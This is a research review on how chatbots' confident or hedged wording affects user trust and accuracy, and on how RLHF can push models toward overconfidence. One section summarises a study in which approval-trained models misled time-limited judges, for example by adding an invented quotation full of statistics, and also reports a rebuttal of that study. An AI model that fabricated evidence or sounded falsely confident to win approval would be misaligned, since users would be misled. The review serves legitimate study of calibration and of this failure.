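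### A trivia game about capital cities

Zhou and colleagues had people play a game with an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. Every question was about the capital of a country. The researchers chose the countries whose capitals users of an online quiz site found hardest, so that players would have to go by Marvin's wording. Players could either rely on Marvin or say they would look the answer up later.

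In the first version, 25 people saw only the opening of each reply, such as "I think it's". They relied on boosted or plain openings about 90% of the time and on hedged ones about 10% of the time.

Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds with complete answers and learned after each round how they had done. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on Marvin would end with zero, the same as a player who always looked the answer up.

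For one group, Marvin boosted only right answers and hedged only wrong ones. These players made the right choice in 97% of rounds. The other two groups got five misleading answers in the first 20 rounds, after which the wording was as reliable as in the first group:

| Misleading answers | Right choices, misleading period | Right choices, later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers with boosters | 76% | 86% |
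| Five right answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

The early scores are unsurprising, because someone who trusted every booster and no hedge would have chosen correctly in 15 of the first 20 rounds, or 75%. The same rule would have given a perfect score in the later rounds, but the group that had seen false boosters reached only 86%. These players relied on 9% of hedged answers, all of them wrong. That is too few to explain the shortfall, so they must also have rejected correct answers that Marvin had boosted.

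Overconfidence therefore did more lasting damage to trust than excessive hedging, at least over 50 rounds, and people remained distrustful after the confident mistakes stopped. People who got feedback in the adviser experiments also lost faith in confident sources that made mistakes.

The groups were small. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones, which probably makes people look better at using the markers than they are. Marvin's hedges also separated right answers from wrong ones more cleanly than any real chatbot's do.

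### Medical answers that people liked less and used better

Kim, Liao and colleagues measured both approval and benefit in their 2024 experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople couldn't answer. Three groups saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, and a fourth group saw no AI replies. All four groups could search the web.

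The AI answered four questions correctly and four incorrectly. One group saw only answers without hedges. Another saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" on half the answers, and a third saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right.

| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
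|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Desire to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Participant's final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system but more accurate when they used it. All three differences from the plain group are statistically significant, whereas impersonal hedges produced no significant differences. A developer who chose the version people most wanted to use would therefore have rejected the one that most improved their accuracy.

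Random hedges helped, seemingly because seeing some of them made people warier of the system as a whole. Within the first-person group, participants were right 75.7% of the time when the answer had a hedge and 73.6% when it didn't, which is not a significant difference. Both figures are well above the plain group's 63.9%, although they come from separate statistical models. Particular hedges also prompted some checking, since participants reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

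Wariness pays when half the answers are wrong, but it might not with a better chatbot. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right (from 92.2% to 89.2%) and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong (from 43.6% to 52.0%). If $w$ is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, randomly placed hedges raise accuracy overall only if

$$8.4\,w > 3.0\,(1-w), \quad \text{or} \quad w > \frac{3.0}{11.4} \approx 0.26$$

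The same calculation for the impersonal hedges gives about 0.43. These estimates are rough and leave out the general wariness, but they suggest that scattering "I'm not sure" over the answers of a chatbot that is right 95% of the time would do slightly more harm than good.

The group without AI answered as accurately as the group that saw first-person hedges, so hedging only made up for the harm done by a poor assistant. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Lower trust helps only when the answers people distrust are incorrect.

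### Knowing that an answer is doubtful

People can't look inside a model, so they have to judge its answers from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information people miss as a result. Their 301 participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

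The researchers compared how well participants' estimates and the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. The internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, these participants also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

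In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the models' explanations and whether they were worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Participants gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident, so they understood the hedges well enough. But their estimates also rose with length. People found GPT-3.5's answers more believable with long explanations (median 115 words) than with short ones (median 34), but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Raters tend to prefer longer answers, so length too may win approval without helping readers.

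The researchers then simulated a model that words its answers to fit its internal probability. They kept only the responses whose wording already matched, with "not sure" for low probabilities and "sure" for high ones. Participants' estimates for these responses were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better.

But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They had learned which of the model's answers to doubt, but they had no better answers to replace them with. Across these experiments, participants were right 33% of the time when they overruled the model, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

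A simple model shows when a hedge pays off. Suppose a reader accepts every unhedged answer and works out an independent answer whenever the chatbot hedges. Let $s$ be the share of answers with a hedge, $h$ the share of those that are right, and $k$ the share of the same questions that the reader would get right alone. The change in the reader's accuracy is then

$$\Delta = s\,(k - h)$$

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 36% of the answers models hedged in its tests were right. If a chatbot hedges a fifth of its answers and readers answer those questions themselves, a reader who gets 74% of them right, like Kim and colleagues' web searchers, gains 7.6 percentage points in overall accuracy. A reader who gets 33% right loses 0.6 points. The 7.6-point gain is probably an overestimate, because questions that a model hedges on are likely to be hard for people too. But the comparison helps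 explain why hedges improved answers in an experiment that allowed web searches and not in one where people had few other ways to find the answer.

### Hedges that track error

Even readers who can check answers need hedges to mark the answers most likely to be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* reports that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a reader who checked only the hedged answers would miss about three quarters of the errors. Hedging scored only 0.56 at separating wrong answers from right ones, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

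The models were particularly poor at explaining what was uncertain. Some questions left out who or what they referred to, so a model that answered had to guess. Only 27 of 471 such answers stated the assumption or mentioned the missing context first.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much the placement of hedges matters. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a human helper sees a target pattern and an AI worker, GPT-4.1, sees 24 similar-looking pieces. The helper might say "place the pink spiral piece at the top left" when two pieces fit that description. The AI places one of them and reports back, often in the helper's own vague words. The helper can't see which one the AI chose.

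The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 members of the British public, who took the helper's point of view. For each move, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the AI had picked the intended piece, and said whether they would accept the move. The AI was right on only about 36% of the moves.

Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves. The "rating gap" is the average rating for right moves minus the average for wrong ones:

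| What participants saw | Rating gap | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | -0.1 | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Original message plus a precise description of the piece | 16.8 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves only | 27.7 | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 8.8 | 60.1% | 50.2% |
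| Original message, with the board visible | 26.6 | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, people could not tell which moves were right. With precise descriptions and well-placed hedges, they did about as well as people who could see the board. However, the researchers used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which no chatbot can do.

More than half of the improvement in the rating gap came from the descriptions, which gave participants something to compare with the helper's instruction. Adding the well-placed hedges widened the gap by another 10.9 points, but not significantly. The hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves by about 21 points, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

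For the version based on the model's own uncertainty, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the intended one and calculated the entropy of its reply, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to piece $i$. The researchers added a hedge whenever $H$ was above 1.34, roughly its value for four equally likely pieces. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so the hedges were placed barely better than at random.

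Misplaced hedges made participants less likely to accept correct moves. Participants accepted the 13 correct moves that got a hedge 49% of the time, compared with 87% when they saw the same moves with a description and no hedge. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. The results point in that direction, but the overall difference between the hedged version and descriptions alone was not statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that well-placed hedges work better than badly placed ones.

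Newer models might place hedges better, though probably not by much. For GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the same entropy measure scored between 0.55 and 0.66 at separating the models' own correct moves from their incorrect ones. When GPT-5.5 saw the puzzle as an image, it asked for clarification on only 6% of instructions.

Hedging a right answer also hurts readers in ordinary fact-checking. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. The AI was always right on the factual claims, though participants didn't know that. Across both tasks, people moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale when it hedged, 13.2 points when it used boosters and 15.6 points when its tone was neutral. They moved away from its position in 23% of cases when it hedged and about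 18% otherwise, which for the factual claims meant moving further from the truth.

The neutral tone did best here, as plain statements did in Zhou and colleagues' preference data. So when the answer is right, the wording that raters approve of may also be the most useful to readers. What raters approve of and what helps readers differ mainly when the answer is wrong.

### Bars, diagrams and coloured words

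A chatbot could also display its uncertainty instead of putting it into words. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three displays on 192 people. The medical questions were much like those of Kim and colleagues, and the AI was again right half the time. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw the answer with its less certain words shaded in red. The fourth group got no uncertainty information.

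None of the displays made people more accurate. The group with no display got 65.7% of the questions right, and the other groups got between 61.7% and 64.8%, with no significant differences.

The displays changed how people behaved, sometimes for the worse. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no display (73.0% against 67.4%). Those who saw the diagram checked less, opening the AI's links on 32% of questions compared with 56%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answer's reliability without outside sources. If so, it gave them a reason to check less without making them better at spotting errors.

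Poor scores may explain the result. The researchers used typical methods for estimating uncertainty, deliberately didn't select for quality, and note that such estimates are often overconfident. So the result doesn't rule out a benefit from accurate scores.

Accurate percentages may not be enough, though. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024), laypeople judged photographs of skin for signs of cancer with help from an AI that was right on 12 of 15 cases. Correcting the AI's percentages to match its real accuracy brought no significant benefit over the uncorrected ones. But presenting the corrected figure as a frequency, such as "nine out of ten similar cases", seemed to help people rely on the AI more appropriately.

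### Does the reader's own knowledge matter?

Most of these experiments can't show whether hedging affects experts differently, because their participants didn't know the subject. Zhou and colleagues picked questions that players were unlikely to know, and Kim and colleagues picked ones that most laypeople couldn't answer. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded anyone with a medical job, and Cao and colleagues studied novices by design.

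Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they expected to do on each topic. With GPT-3.5's answers, those who rated their own knowledge above 50% scored 0.600 at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the rest scored 0.579, which isn't convincing evidence of a difference. But the participants were members of the public rating themselves, and people who feel knowledgeable about a topic aren't necessarily experts in it.

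Wu and colleagues found that the AI's tone affected people who were unsure of their first judgement more than people who were confident in it. This fits the idea that people rely less on tone when they have other evidence, although a confident belief can also be mistaken.

Expertise might make people less willing to take an AI's advice, however it is worded. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites earlier research in which experts tended to discount even good recommendations, while novices followed poor ones. If so, hedges would help novices most, because they accept too much advice, and might make experts reject even more good advice.

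*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found a similar difference with investment advice. People with less investment expertise moved further towards the AI's suggestions, but those with more expertise rated the AI as more morally trustworthy. An expert's favourable rating is therefore a poor guide to how much the expert would rely on the answer. The experiment didn't vary hedging.

The formula for the value of a hedge suggests that professionals could gain more than laypeople from the same warning. A doctor who sees "I'm not sure" next to a doubtful drug dose may know the right dose or where to find it, which makes $k$ larger. But a doctor who would have spotted the error anyway gains nothing from the hedge. Repeating Kim and colleagues' experiment with doctors, and placing the hedges where the AI is most likely to be wrong, would show which effect is larger.

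## How do ratings change the way a model expresses confidence?

Readers who can't check a model's answers do best when it hedges the doubtful ones. RLHF rewards the model for giving answers that raters are likely to prefer, not for helping readers in this way. In theory, this can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. It is much harder to establish how much of the overconfidence in real models began with raters, because other parts of training also push models toward overconfidence.

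### How training exaggerates a small preference

In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' reward scores is the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that a rater picks the first answer over the second.

Suppose two answers make the same claim, one confidently and one with a hedge, and 55% of raters prefer the confident wording. The gap between the two answers, in log-odds, is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

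Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Without the penalty, the model might learn to produce strange text that happens to score well. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of this training is

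$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.20 in favor of the confident wording multiplies its odds by about 7.4. If the model used the two wordings equally often before training, it uses the confident one about 88% of the time afterward, although the raters were split 55 to 45.

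The result depends on the penalty and the starting point as well as on the raters:

| Raters who prefer the confident wording | β | Model's use of it before | Model's use of it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 55% | 0.1 | 50% | 88% |
| 55% | 0.05 | 50% | 98% |
| 55% | 0.1 | 20% | 65% |
| 52% | 0.1 | 50% | 69% |

The model copies the raters' proportions only in the first row. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) write in *Just Ask for Calibration* that reinforcement learning encourages a model to favour the most preferred answers instead of matching how often each answer occurs. In theory, direct preference optimisation (DPO) leads to the same result.

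Zhou and colleagues found preferences of about 52% to 55% for plain texts over hedged ones, so even this mild dislike of hedging could matter. But 88% is the end point of an idealised process. Developers usually stop before reaching it, and a reward model may estimate the raters' preference badly.

A preference for confident wording also makes hedges less useful if it applies equally to right and wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and sounds confident on 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Multiplying the odds of sounding confident by 7.4 raises those figures to 97% and 88%. The remaining hedges are a better warning than before, since 29% of hedged answers are right instead of 38%, but the model now hedges only 12% of its wrong answers, down from 50%.

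### Boosters and hedges before and after RLHF

Zhou and colleagues compared the wording of three GPT-3 models from different stages of training. OpenAI trained the base model, davinci, only to predict text. OpenAI also trained text-davinci-002 on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. The first two models used more hedges than boosters, while text-davinci-003 did the reverse.

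Meta's LLaMA-2 models showed the same reversal between their base and chat versions. Meta trained the chat versions with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

The prompts probably explain why RLHF would produce more boosters even though raters in the preference datasets liked boosters slightly less than plain statements. Of the 49 prompts, 40 asked the model to express how certain it was, so a plain statement would not have followed the instructions. The model mainly had to choose between boosters and hedges, and raters tended to prefer boosters to hedges. If 52% of raters preferred the booster, training with β = 0.1 would more than double its odds relative to the hedge. The ratings used to train GPT-3 may have differed from those in these datasets.

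RLHF doesn't always have this effect. Six of the nine chatbots in the main test used significantly more boosters than hedges, but the smallest LLaMA-2 chat model and Claude Instant used more hedges. The GPT-3 comparison has only one model per stage, and OpenAI may have changed other things between versions. The comparison is evidence that the rating stage can change a model's wording, which is part of the third claim in the hypothesis, but it doesn't test whether different raters would have had different effects.

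### Why internal probabilities become less reliable

The best-known evidence that this kind of training harms calibration comes from two charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The charts compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options with how often those options were right. The base model was well calibrated, but the model was less so after reinforcement learning.

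Base models tend to be calibrated because overconfidence and underconfidence both increase their training loss. This loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose one continuation follows 70% of the time and another follows the other 30%. A model that gives the first a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 90% has an average loss of 0.76. Kalai and colleagues show more generally that if a model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce its loss, so a well-trained base model should have little error of this kind left.

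Reinforcement learning removes this incentive, even when nobody prefers a confident tone. Imagine a set of questions that the model can't tell apart, where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A perfect grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so A earns 0.6 points on average and B earns 0.4. If the model starts with probabilities of 60% and 40% and β is 0.1, then after training

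$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{0.6}{0.4} \times e^{(0.6 - 0.4)/0.1} \approx 11.1$$

The model now gives A a probability of about 92%, but A is still right only 60% of the time. The GPT-4 charts could therefore look the way they do even if the raters had no bias against doubt.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found a similar loss of calibration in newer open models. They gave 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of models, each pair consisting of a base model and a version with further training. They counted wrong answers to which a model had given an average probability of at least 95% per token (a word or part of a word). The further-trained versions made 10 to 35 times as many of these confident errors. For Mistral-7B, the number rose from 97 to 1,366. Its accuracy also fell, from 52.3% to 41.6%, but far too little to explain the increase.

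Huang and colleagues also followed models through the stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning concentrated probability on fewer answers. Preference training then widened the gap between the most probable answer and the others, even when that answer was wrong.

Other comparisons suggest that preference training harms calibration more than supervised fine-tuning does. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions were better calibrated. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034, whereas DPO and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO made confidence less reliable. This fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as base training. But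 these studies measured confidence derived from probabilities, and a model's wording may not change in the same way.

### Asking a model how sure it is

Tian and colleagues found that when models trained with RLHF stated their confidence, it was often more accurate than the confidence implied by their sampled answers. The researchers estimated each model's internal probability from ten answers to the same question, then compared it with a percentage the model gave when asked and with a phrase, such as "highly likely", that it chose from a list. They converted the phrases to numbers using a survey of 123 people.

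These are the calibration errors for two of the models, where lower is better:

| Model and questions | Repeated answers | Stated percentage | Chosen phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.051 |
| GPT-4, science exams | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.148 |
| GPT-4, common misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.241 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, trivia | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.179 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, science exams | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.071 |
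| Llama-2-70B-Chat, common misconceptions | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.376 |

GPT-4 did better when it expressed its confidence as a percentage or a phrase on all three sets of questions. Llama-2 usually did too, although its phrases were worse than repeated sampling on trivia. Its advantage was also less consistent on other measures.

So damage to a model's internal probabilities doesn't necessarily carry over to its stated confidence. The experiment doesn't show that RLHF improved stated confidence, because it didn't include the same comparison on these models before RLHF. It also measured how well the models could state their confidence when asked, and few people ask in ordinary use.

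### Reward models that favour high confidence scores

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) linked reward scores to stated confidence more directly. They first asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Llama3-8B and Tulu-2-7B gave a fairly wide range of ratings after supervised fine-tuning, but versions with further preference training gave mostly high ones.

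The researchers suspected that the reward models favoured confident answers, so they added random confidence scores to pairs of answers from a standard test. Each pair had a better answer, labelled "chosen", and a worse one, labelled "rejected". When two copies of the same answer had different confidence scores, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with high confidence (7 to 10) over the one with low confidence (0 to 3), whether the answer was chosen or rejected. They also scored the rejected answer above the chosen one much more often when the rejected answer had high confidence and the chosen one had low confidence.

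The reward models can't simply have copied this bias from the raters' choices. Leng and colleagues note that reward models' training data generally contain no explicit confidence scores, so raters would rarely have had the chance to reward a "9" over a "2". The reward models may have generalised from other signs of confidence in the ratings. They may also have inherited the preference from the language models they were built on, since a high number often accompanies praise in ordinary text.

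Leng and colleagues tried two corrections, both named after proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm they used. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on chosen and rejected answers with high and low confidence scores attached. It minimises

$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(r_{\text{chosen, high}} - r_{\text{chosen, low}}\bigr) - \ln\sigma\bigl(r_{\text{rejected, low}} - r_{\text{rejected, high}}\bigr)$$

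Here σ is the Bradley-Terry function that turns a difference in reward into a probability. The loss falls when the reward model gives higher rewards to high confidence on a chosen answer and to low confidence on a rejected one.

The other correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence score from an answer, gets a reward $\hat{r}$ for the rest, and compares this with a running average $\bar{r}$ of recent rewards. If $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

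$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 2. An answer that earns 3 gets a final reward of 3.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 2.4 if it states 20%. An answer that earns 1 gets 0.2 with 90% confidence and 1.6 with 20%. The model therefore earns more by stating high confidence in answers that score above the average and low confidence in those that score below it.

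To separate the effect of the corrections from that of the prompts, the researchers also trained a model with the original reward model but asked for confidence scores in some of the training prompts. These are the results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, when it answered without reasoning first:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Approximate average confidence | Separation of right from wrong |
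|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 20.8 | 93% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 | 94% | 0.58 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 22.2 | 100% | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1 | 89% | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6 | 82% | 0.58 |

The average confidence figures are estimates, because the paper doesn't report them. Each is the sum of accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE). This sum is never lower than the true average, and is close to it when a model is overconfident almost everywhere.

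Ordinary PPO degraded calibration less than Leng and colleagues' summary suggests. For Llama3-8B, it lowered the ECE in 9 of 12 comparisons because accuracy rose by more than confidence did. For Mistral-7B, the ECE for direct answers rose in 5 of 6 comparisons, but always by less than two points.

The effect of the biased reward model was clearer when the training prompts asked for confidence scores. Llama3-8B then expressed almost total confidence on CommonsenseQA, and its scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE was higher than the supervised model's in 9 of 12 comparisons. The formula for reward training roughly predicts this, because the model could raise its reward just by writing a higher confidence score.

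Both corrections reduced overconfidence with little or no loss of accuracy, and scores on two tests of general helpfulness stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. PPO-C lowered the model's confidence overall, but on CommonsenseQA, neither correction made its confidence a better guide to which answers were right than the supervised model's had been.

Neither correction uses an answer key, which saves the work of writing one but leaves both dependent on ratings. They train a model to be confident in answers that score well, so if raters often approve of a wrong answer, the model may learn to be confident in it too.

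### Approval without matching accuracy

A model can also become more convincing without changing how it hedges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on approval makes answers look better than they are. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

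For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgments people made about similar arguments with no time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, the model was rewarded if its program passed two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked code in a pilot study.

After the models were trained, 35 people recruited through Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. These time limits did not apply to the people whose ratings had trained the models.

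| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

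The trained model seems to have persuaded people mainly through its evidence and arguments. In one example about academic publishing, the trained and untrained versions both began "I think Answer B is right", but the trained version added an invented quotation full of statistics, and the person judging it agreed because of those statistics. Someone counting hedging words would find the same hedge in both answers.

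In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in Wen and colleagues' experiments that made the training setup unrealistic and prone to exploitation. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They dispute whether these experiments show that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, not whether the incentive exists. Wen and colleagues' percentages therefore deserve little weight, and the study would provide little evidence about hedging even if they were right.

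### Causes other than raters

Confident wording may come partly from the text that base models learn from. Much written text states facts plainly, and Zhou and colleagues suggest adding podcasts and conversations to the training data so that models learn a wider range of hedges. When their prompts asked only for an answer, at most 5% of the chatbots' replies contained any hedge or booster. A model that rarely hedges before training on ratings will still rarely hedge afterwards, even if raters don't care about tone, because that training rescales its existing probabilities. However, the base models they tested used more hedges than boosters, so base training doesn't explain the later shift towards boosters well.

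Supervised fine-tuning could account for some of the change. If people write example answers in an assured tone, the model learns to imitate it before anyone compares two answers. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined versions of the Tülu 3 models from successive stages of training and found that habits learned from example answers generally survived the later stages, though some became stronger and others weaker, in no clear pattern. The study didn't focus on confidence. After training on OpenAI's examples, text-davinci-002 still used more hedges than boosters, so the effect probably depends on the examples.

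The chat format also seems to matter. Models with supervised fine-tuning often begin replies with words like "Certainly" or "Sure", and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) examines whether such models are badly calibrated in general or only when they follow a chat format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites research by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

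Huang and colleagues measured the effect of the format by giving further-trained models the bare prompts they had used for base models:

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, chat format | Confident errors, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that changes inside the models account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts don't fit that conclusion well. Removing the chat format eliminated 49% of the increase over the base model for Mistral, 66% for Qwen and 85% for LLaMA. The models presumably learned to respond to the format this way in training, but they could have learned it from example conversations as easily as from ratings.

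Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on the benchmarks that developers use to compare them. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing is the better strategy however small the chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score below an answer containing errors.

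This argument is a better explanation of why a model would guess than of why the guess would sound confident. "I think it's Nouakchott" would probably earn full marks on most such tests, because they check the answer and not its tone. Kalai and colleagues also don't test how much benchmark scores influence developers' choices. Still, the pressure to guess would exist with any group of raters, because a company could hire only experts who favor careful hedging and then release whichever version of its model scored highest on the benchmarks by guessing.

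### How much of the overconfidence comes from raters?

None of these studies measures how much of the overconfidence comes from raters, and their results don't support a reliable estimate. Comparing a model before and after RLHF shows only the combined effect of the raters' preferences, the reward model's mistakes and the training method's tendency to exaggerate small differences.

Isolating the raters' part would require training the same model twice, once on the original ratings and once on ratings adjusted so that tone made no difference. If $O$ is the model's overconfidence, the share due to raters' preferences about tone is

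$$\frac{O_{\text{original ratings}} - O_{\text{tone-neutral ratings}}}{O_{\text{original ratings}} - O_{\text{before RLHF}}}$$

For example, if overconfidence rose from 10 points to 30 with the original ratings but only to 22 with the neutral ones, the raters' preferences would account for 8 of the 20 added points, or 40%. That share would not include any effect of raters approving wrong answers.

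Leng and colleagues come closest to this comparison, although they changed the reward model and not the ratings. For direct answers from Llama3-8B, replacing the original reward model with the PPO-M version reduced calibration error on CommonsenseQA by 46%. Across all six question sets, the reduction ranged from 4% to 72%. These figures probably overstate the effect of the original reward model's bias, because PPO-M goes beyond removing that bias and rewards low confidence on rejected answers. They also concern confidence scores that the model gave on request. Raters had rarely seen such scores, so the figures don't measure how much of the overconfidence in the model's ordinary wording comes from raters.

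## How does the mix of lay and expert raters affect a model's confidence?

If lay raters favour confident wording and experts favour hedges on doubtful answers, a model trained mostly on lay ratings should sound more confident than one trained mostly on expert ratings. No published experiment appears to have tested this by training models on different rater mixes and measuring how confident they sound. A worked example can still show how large the effect might be and what it depends on.

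### An illustrative rater mix

This example uses invented numbers. Raters compare two wordings of the same answer, one confident and one hedged. Lay raters can't tell whether the answer is right, so they choose the confident wording 65% of the time either way. Experts choose it 75% of the time when the answer is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong.

If $e$ is the experts' share of the comparisons, the whole pool chooses the confident wording at these rates:

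$$\text{right answers: } 0.65(1-e) + 0.75e = 0.65 + 0.10e$$

$$\text{wrong answers: } 0.65(1-e) + 0.20e = 0.65 - 0.45e$$

The rate for wrong answers falls to one half when the share of experts, $e$, is 1/3. Training pushes the model towards confident wording on its wrong answers if the share is lower than that, and towards hedging if it is higher.

Reward training exaggerates the rater pool's preferences. The last column below applies if the model used both wordings equally often before training and β, the strength of the penalty for changing the model, is 0.1.

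| Expert share | Pool chooses confident wording for wrong answers | Trained model sounds confident on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 56% | 92% |
| 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 47% | 23% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 5% |

The model sounds confident in more than 99% of its right answers at every mix of raters. For wrong answers, raising the share of experts from zero to 20% makes little difference, but raising it from 20% to 50% almost eliminates the false confidence. A developer who added a few experts and saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that rater expertise doesn't matter.

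The one-third threshold depends on the invented preferences. If lay raters choose the confident wording of a wrong answer at rate $L$ and experts at rate $X$, the pool is evenly split when

$$e = \frac{L - 0.5}{L - X}$$

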